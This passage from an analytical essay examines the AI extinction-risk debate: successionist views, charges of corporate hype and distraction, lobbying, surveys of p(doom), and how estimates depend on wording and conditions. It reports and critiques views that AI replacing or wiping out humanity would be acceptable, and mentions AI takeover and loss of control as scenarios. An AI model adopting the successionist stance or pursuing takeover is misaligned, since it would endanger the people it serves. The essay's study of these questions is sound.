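Sutton sounded less protective in a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. The writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," Sutton said. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". That is hard to reconcile with his hope that the change will be voluntary. But he doesn't expect a massacre. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told an audience there that humans and AI can both flourish through "decentralized cooperation". In short, he expects AI to succeed us, hopes this will happen by consent, and doesn't regard human extinction as bad in every case.

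The moral claim behind successionism is that consciousness is worth the same in silicon as in flesh. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that AI may replace the people who already exist. A newborn baby matters as much as its parents, but that doesn't justify killing them for its sake. Successionism could also fail on its own terms, because a machine capable of destroying humanity might be unable to keep a civilization going without humans, leaving no successor.

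The most famous successionist remark is one that Musk attributes to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes Musk's April 2026 testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he described an old argument with Page. Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" and then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Fortune (2026) noted that Musk attributed OpenAI's entire origin to this insult.

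This is Musk's recollection of a private conversation, given under oath but in a case where it helped him. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it an "oft-told story", but repetition doesn't make it better evidence. Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* gives it some support. According to the Journal essay, Tegmark describes Page arguing passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark also mentions the accusation of speciesism. So Page probably did defend something like successionism, but Musk's word is the only evidence that he said everyone's death would be fine.

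### How common successionism is

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers or investors on how many of them support successionism, so the best evidence is the impressions of people who know them, which agree fairly well that few do. The Journal essay calls it "a niche position". It quotes Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, who has heard AI researchers say at dinners and parties that having children makes people excessively committed to the human species. He thinks few believe this, but that those who do hold positions "of great influence". Shapiro (2026), who used to be a successionist himself, describes its advocates in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* as a "growing, but still small" chorus.

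In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that she has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. She doesn't think this position is common, and says that most people there want humanity to survive. Daniel Faggella, who hosted a symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor" to humanity, also acknowledged that the position is unusual. When the former congressman Brad Carson said at the symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

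In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites an estimate by Teslo that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports "handover", meaning that people would let a trusted AI direct humanity's future. This estimate doesn't measure indifference to extinction, because people stay alive in a handover, though many people concerned about AI risk would consider the loss of control a catastrophe in itself. The estimate is also about people who work on AI safety, not accelerationists.

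Successionism isn't confined to people who want faster AI. Arc quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky saying in 1998, when he was a teenager, that "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". (The Singularity is the moment when technology starts to change too fast for people to follow.) He later became the best-known advocate of stopping AI development. Faggella's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* presents the cosmologist Martin Rees, who helped found a Cambridge center for studying existential risk, as holding a conditional version of successionism.

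### Whom the charge fits

Some people who favor AI progress have said that human extinction could be acceptable, so the charge passes the first of the three questions for judging an attribution. It seems to fail the second, because even critics who know these people describe successionists, as those who hold this view are called, as a small minority.

The third question is whether the argument depends on the belief, and the answer varies by person. Sutton's optimism does depend on giving human survival no special priority, so it is fair to hold that against him. Andreessen's argument depends on human lives mattering, because otherwise there would be nothing wrong with the deaths he blames on delay. Quoting Sutton to answer Andreessen, or Belrose and Pope, is therefore a weak man, and refuting Sutton does not refute their arguments.

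Émile P. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that successionists are only one kind of "pro-extinctionist". Others want to become a new species themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres counts Sam Altman among these and says he doesn't appear to be a successionist. Torres grants that someone can want such "posthumans" to exist alongside ordinary people, but thinks such coexistence is "totally implausible", because the posthumans would have no use for us and would want our resources.

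People who expect to coexist with posthumans aren't indifferent to extinction just because Torres predicts, perhaps correctly, that their plan would cause it. By the same reasoning, one could say that people concerned about AI risk want millions of people to die of cancer, because Andreessen thinks a pause would have that effect. Torres's category is also so broad that it includes Yudkowsky, so it can't distinguish people who want faster AI from people who want to stop it.

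### Careless conduct by people who care

People worried about extinction can reply, without guessing at developers' motives, that if developers are taking a large risk with everyone's lives, whether they are careful matters much more than whether they love humanity. A drunk driver may sincerely want everyone to get home and still endanger the passengers.

According to Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Jacob Coxon said in September 2026 that almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic shares his fear of extinction, and that the companies still aren't "acting responsibly". If he is right, people who take extinction seriously can be as reckless as people who don't.

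Optimists can answer that speed isn't reckless if the risk is low, but even a low risk may justify delay. If Belrose and Pope are right that the risk is 1%, and if a year's delay spent on safety work would halve it, the delay would save 40 million lives on average. To save as many by arriving a year earlier, AI would have to prevent nearly two thirds of the world's deaths that year.

Belrose would reject the assumption that a delay halves the risk. She has argued that a pause would backfire, partly because researchers learn how to control AI by working with the most capable systems. If she is right, going faster could be the careful choice even for someone whose only aim is to keep people alive.

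## Testing the charges of corporate hype and distraction

Critics of extinction warnings often make two claims at once. The first is that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to win regulation that hurts smaller rivals. The second is that this talk crowds out concern for harm that AI does now. Either claim can be true without the other, since a warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it distracts people.

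The charge of corporate hype is partly fair to the companies, but it doesn't fit many of the other people who give the warnings. The charge of distraction has failed its best test so far, but that test measured people's opinions, not budgets or laws.

### The case against the companies

Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the first claim in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023. He borrowed an idea that economists illustrate with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal alcohol. In Andreessen's version, as SiliconANGLE (2023) summarized it, the Baptists spread a moral panic and the Bootleggers exploit it. The Bootleggers want regulatory capture, which means bending an industry's rules to suit themselves.

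Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, as a precedent. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. He thinks this can happen even when the Baptists (the sincere reformers) are right, so this part of his argument doesn't depend on the warnings about AI being wrong.

He goes further, suggesting that people who build AI exaggerate its dangers to claim credit for the importance of their work. He says safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and calls the movement around them a cult. The cult accusation is hard to reconcile with the hype theory, because people in a cult generally believe what they say.

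Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told The Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that the biggest technology companies wanted strict rules to shut down competition. He said they were using the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to get those rules, Business Insider reported. Present-harms critics are also suspicious of the companies, but they want more regulation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that year that "end-of-humanity hype" draws attention away from real harm and serves the industry's interests.

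In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

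Part of Sacks's version can be checked. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, California's AI safety law, a month earlier. The law's main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so very few startups have to meet them. Sacks could reply that a patchwork of state laws would still burden a startup that hopes to grow.

### People with nothing to sell

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and people who suspect the warning is a sales pitch usually point to them. But the university professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely.

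The list gives the signers' jobs but not their investments, so it is hard to say how many had no stake in an AI company. Some professors advise startups or own shares. Others receive grants for safety research, and Andreessen would count them as Bootleggers. Still, the theory that extinction warnings are advertising does not easily account for Russell, who was warning in February 2026 that technology companies were playing "Russian roulette" with humanity (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

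The Center for AI Safety has since turned against Anthropic. On November 18, 2026, just before the company went public, the center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They include Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who heads the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. But Steven Pinker, Gary Marcus, and Guillaume Verdon, the accelerationist who posts as Beff Jezos, also signed.

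These people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all. Soares thinks the danger is real and that Anthropic is exploiting it, so he can accept much of the hype charge without doubting the warning. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Critics who treat the movement as Anthropic's publicity department have missed this split.

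The worry is also older than the companies. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) rejects the argument for extinction but traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, before anyone was selling chatbots. Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The companies therefore probably did not invent the worry, though they could still be using it to make money.

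### What the companies have done

The media scholar Dave Karpf makes a better version of the charge about motives, because his doesn't require anyone to be lying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower AI development and noted that such advocacy gets Anthropic accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Karpf replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares.

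Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. For example, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company with nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic had already promised to allow this. Karpf doubts the evaluators would stay independent, because he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually if they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn.

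This is a good reason to distrust the proposal, but it is weak evidence of motive. A company would adopt a practice early and then ask for a law requiring it of everyone whether it sincerely thought the practice was necessary or wanted to hold back its rivals. Karpf admits that people who trust Amodei will read the essay as responsible leadership and people who think he is a huckster will read it as "more hucksterdom".

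Conduct is better evidence of sincerity when a sincere company and a cynical one would behave differently, as they might when safety costs money. On this test the companies' record is mixed. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both also released flagship models and filed to sell shares in the same fortnight. They might answer that a global slowdown is worth having even if stopping alone isn't, but that answer also strongly favors their own interests.

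Anthropic's filing for investors included more than 90 pages of risks, among them "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The company also warned that its position on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). This warning is some evidence that the company is sincere, because a company that used safety as advertising wouldn't usually tell investors that the advertising could lose them money. But the evidence is weak, because lawyers put almost every conceivable danger into these filings to prevent shareholders from suing over omissions.

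### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a delay that looked more expensive. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

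Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project were less impressed. They estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A six-week delay postpones these capabilities by only a few days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

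Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. He predicts that if the company keeps waiting while AI is speeding up AI research, full automation of that research will come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates aren't independent.

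These forecasts are a reason to doubt that the pretraining delay makes anyone much safer, but they don't show that it cost Anthropic little. The cost depends on how much business the company loses by releasing a model later, and it is better evidence about motive than the number of days. The delay also wasn't Anthropic's only sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

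The timing doesn't help much in testing the charge of hype either. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, so a cynic can say he hid bad news until the shares had sold. But a cynic could also have called the announcement an advertisement if he had made it two weeks before the debut.

### Lobbying records

Lobbying disclosures show who is spending, though they are a poor guide to motive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, nearly three times as much as before, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly their usual amounts. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports these figures, citing the Financial Times. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, in *Meta tops Big Tech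 lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of 2026.

The companies best known for warning about extinction are not the biggest lobbyists, though their spending is growing fast. According to Digi.no, the industry has been trying to limit regulation, whereas Ng's theory predicts that the largest companies want strict rules. Anthropic fits his theory better than the others because it openly asks for new rules. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the New York Post that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

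### The mirror charge

People who worry about extinction sometimes make the reverse accusation, that skeptics and optimists speak for the industry's financial interests. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists, and Jensen Huang sells AI chips. Andreessen says that anyone who receives a salary or grant to foster AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger". If that rule is sound, it should also apply to people who make money from AI optimism, and Andreessen stands to gain much more than a safety researcher does.

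Both sides have put money into elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few individuals, including Andreessen and Sam Altman, gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Earle reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that favors regulation. If the $180 million includes all of that, the other donors gave about $140 million. Leading the Future, a rival group with links to OpenAI, attacked Alex Bores, who lost his race for Congress despite support from Anthropic's side.

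None of this shows that Andreessen is insincere. He says that slowing AI down kills people, and someone who believed that would gladly spend millions to prevent a slowdown. We would expect the same spending from a sincere accelerationist as from a greedy one, just as we would expect Anthropic's proposals from either a sincere safety company or a greedy one.

The mirror charge also fails for much of the group. Arvind Narayanan, Melanie Mitchell and Bender are academics, and Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google over the stochastic parrots paper. Skepticism is also at least as old as the worry. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in 1965, the year of Good's paper. Before ChatGPT came out, experts were already complaining that talk of superintelligence might distract from present problems, according to *Expert views about missing AI narratives*.

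### Why motive doesn't settle the argument

Even if a leaked memo proved that an AI company warns about extinction only to sell its products, the four premises of the argument for AI risk would be just as plausible, since none of them is about what anyone says or why. Similarly, a smoke alarm company's interest in talking about fires doesn't make fires any less likely.

Andreessen concedes in the same essay that it isn't enough to identify the people making an argument and "impugn their motives", and that one should consider the arguments on their merits.

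Motive does matter when listeners have to take someone's word for something, such as how an unreleased model behaves. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 5% chance of being real, and an executive warns about it. If the executive would give the warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, the listener's estimate should rise to about 7%. If she would give it 90% of the time either way, because it is good for sales, the estimate should stay at 5%. Proving that the executive is cynical is therefore a reason to disregard her warning, but not to lower the estimate below 5%.

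### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The claim about effect is easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), Hoes and Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

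One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated immediate risks, existential risks and benefits. Study 1 asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Study 3 asked all three questions. If extinction stories distract people, the group that read them should have rated immediate risks lower. The table shows how much their ratings of immediate risks changed:

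| Study | Question | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce such a large difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

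Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is statistically significant. The one decrease is on the impact question in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This narrowly misses statistical significance, and people who make the distraction charge can fairly cite it. But Study 3 repeated the question with more participants, who each rated every kind of outcome instead of just one, and the effect disappeared. Half the people in Study 2 were British, so a difference between the countries could also explain why the results differ.

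The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Participants in Study 3 still rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that Hoes had called extinction risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. If she was biased, he wrote, it was against concern about extinction.

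But the experiments have limits. People answered right after reading a few headlines, and months of coverage might affect them differently. They could also rate every risk highly, whereas a newspaper's front page has limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about a biased hiring program. Hoes was more careful than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that talking about long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

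A later study suggests that extinction is not a very effective subject for a campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI. They add that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilized the public in a lasting way. If they are right, a company that wanted to frighten the public into demanding regulation would do better to talk about jobs.

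### Money and legislative time

Critics can reply that their distraction argument was never about survey answers. Mitchell made the argument on stage in 2023, and that June the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Both were complaining at least partly about what governments and institutions do. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price disputes the Nature editorial but notes that extinction had come up in the White House, at 10 Downing Street and in the European Parliament. Officials have limited time, so discussing extinction leaves them less for other issues.

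A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

But the reply shows only that institutions could be distracted. Whether they are depends partly on what critics mean by distraction. Suppose a government spends $90 million a year on present harms from AI and $10 million on extinction risk, and after a wave of warnings it spends $100 million and $30 million. The share for present harms has fallen from 90% to 77%, but the amount has grown. A critic can still say that the extra $20 million for extinction risk should have gone to present harms too. Spending it on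 extinction risk would be a waste if that risk is negligible but might be worthwhile if it isn't, so this version of the complaint depends on the argument about risk that it was supposed to avoid.

The stronger version of the distraction charge is that present harms get less attention than they would have without the warnings about extinction. One test would be to count grants, hearings and bills about present harms before and after 2023. The count would be hard to interpret, though, because ChatGPT had just made AI of every kind a much bigger subject. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers that change as a simpler explanation for the hype as well.

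## How likely worried people think catastrophe is

Most people worried about AI who have estimated the probability of catastrophe put it far below certainty, commonly between 10% and 25%. A few prominent ones think catastrophe is almost certain. Critics often argue as though everyone who is worried thinks it is certain, which the word "doomer" also suggests.

These numbers are guesses, and small changes to a question can double them. They are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, but fairly good evidence of what people believe, which is enough to check whether those people's opponents describe them correctly.

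### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine learning researchers about the likelihood of catastrophe four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which was sent to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, responded.

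Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all of them also answered a general question, in which they assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people and said how good or bad the long-run effects would be. The shares in the last column come from the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
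|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same outcome as in the first question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

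The typical researcher therefore puts the chance of something like extinction at about one in 20. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

On the survey's general question, 38% of respondents put the risk at 10% or higher, but only about one in ten put it at 25% or higher. So roughly three quarters of the researchers who gave at least 10% put it below 25%, and those who think catastrophe is nearly certain must be rarer still. More than half of the respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

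Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this explains much. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people quit over the extinction questions. The best reason is that the median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines, which activists can't have produced. But that result also suggests that 5% is partly what people say when they have no settled opinion.

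Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took the survey and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it encouraged "baseless speculation" without specifying how extinction would happen. This is a good reason not to use the answers as forecasts. AI Impacts largely agrees that the answers are unreliable, but says they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

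UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and its answer to the title question is "our survey suggests not". This seems to contradict the AI Impacts survey, but the two are compatible because AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of those asked thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

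AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, and this may be the survey of 1,580 researchers that Scott Alexander cites. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't establish a trend. Wanting a slowdown also doesn't imply a high p(doom), since a 5% chance of losing everything is reason enough for many people.

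### Why the wording matters

The median answer to the second question in the table was twice the median answer to the first, although it should have been lower. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be a more likely cause than all of them together. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The second version probably drew higher answers because mentioning a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine.

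The general question had the lowest mean of the four, even though respondents had to assume that the superhuman machines exist, which should make disaster more likely. They had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Seeing the four other outcomes may have reminded them how many ways things could turn out.

Grace and colleagues also describe a much larger effect, which Karger and colleagues found among college graduates. One group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than other people's. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about superhuman machines don't give lower figures than people who haven't. Even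 so, it would be unwise to build an argument on the difference between 5% and 10%.

The three extinction questions in the AI Impacts survey all include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers can't show how many researchers expect everyone to die. AI Impacts lists this as one of the survey's main limitations and thinks literal extinction may account for a small part of the total.

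"Catastrophe" can mean much less than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The paper's examples of catastrophic outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and humanity has survived many events of that size. Without that context, the result makes the panel sound more frightened than almost anyone else in the debate.

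### What well-known people have said

Individuals' figures have the same problems. The table below includes the date, the outcome and the deadline wherever the person or the source gives one. The figures for Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy come from Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and Yoshua Bengio's comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls his own figure "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton gave his on BBC radio and Dario Amodei at an Axios conference. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, published his in a blog post, *My views on “doom”*.

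| Person | Date | Probability | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | cited in 2025 | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | No deadline |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe | Within a century |
| Neel Nanda | 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | No deadline |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI killing all humans | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Within 30 years |
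| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | No deadline |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | No deadline |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | No deadline |
| Roman Yampolskiy | cited in 2025 | 99% | Existential catastrophe | No deadline |

Only Yampolskiy is close to certain. These people chose to give a number in public, so their average is weak evidence of what worried people in general think. But they include several of the people opponents most often call doomers, and all of those except Yampolskiy put the chance of catastrophe below 50%.

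Because the outcomes and deadlines differ, Hubinger could easily be more pessimistic than Amodei, whose 25% might include outcomes in which most people live.

Christiano's post shows how much even one person's estimates depend on the outcome in question. He gave a 22% chance to people building AI that takes over, a 20% chance to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46% chance to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future by then. An opponent could quote the 46% to make him sound alarmed, or a friend could quote the 20% to make him sound moderate. He also warned that his numbers changed from day to day.

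He has since become more worried about the near future. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. This is among the most alarming statements on the list because the deadline is short. But "high" isn't a specific probability, and many people would use it for a 20% chance of losing control of the world. An AI takeover also wouldn't necessarily mean extinction.

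Time spans often get lost when other people repeat the figures. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* leaves out Hubinger's ten-year time span. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his post in full but then restates it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four. The slip is small, and the essay's main complaint, that no data support such figures, is fair. But the shorter time span makes worried people look as though they are predicting something they will soon have to explain away.

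### Conditional and overall probabilities

Much of the apparent certainty comes from sentences that begin with "if". Suppose Alice thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. She isn't sure they will. Governments might stop them, or progress might stall until someone finds much safer methods. Her beliefs about this century might look like this:

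| What happens | Chance that it happens | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence with present methods | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Someone builds it with much better methods | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Nobody builds it | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |

Her overall p(doom), the sum of the last column, is 32.8%. She can say "if they build it like this, we'll almost certainly die" and also "we'll probably be fine" without contradicting herself.

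Bob agrees with Alice about every number in the third column, but he thinks there is a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence with present methods and a 5% chance of each alternative. His p(doom) is about 86%. He and Alice agree about the technology, but their estimates differ by more than 50 percentage points because they disagree about politics and the pace of research.

A critic who reports Alice's 95% as her p(doom) nearly triples her actual figure of 33%. Quoting the 33% to show that she thinks the technology might well turn out safe also misrepresents her.

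Forecasters also give conditional answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey from May and June 2026. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate rises to 10%. A forecaster who held both views, and thought these were the only two possible scenarios and equally likely, would put the overall chance at 6%. Anyone who reported only the 10% would be giving that forecaster's estimate for the more dangerous scenario, not the overall estimate.

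### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it is probably the source critics most often have in mind when they say that doomers are certain. The title is a conditional claim about superintelligence, and the book limits it to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They wrote "anyone" because they think it makes no difference whether the builder is a careful American company or a reckless dictator.

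Critics who describe Yudkowsky and Soares as near certain about this conditional are right. The two are much less sure about other things. They tell a story about how an AI might kill everyone, but they offer it as one illustration and say that nobody can predict the details. They don't give a date or say that someone will build superintelligence. In the last part of the book, they call for an international treaty to prevent it, which suggests they think it can be stopped.

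The book's authors hope that governments will step in, so predicting that humanity will survive because of government action doesn't refute the book. To refute the title, someone has to argue that present methods could produce a superintelligence that leaves people alive. Someone could also argue that nobody will manage to build a superintelligence, but then the title could still be true and wouldn't matter.

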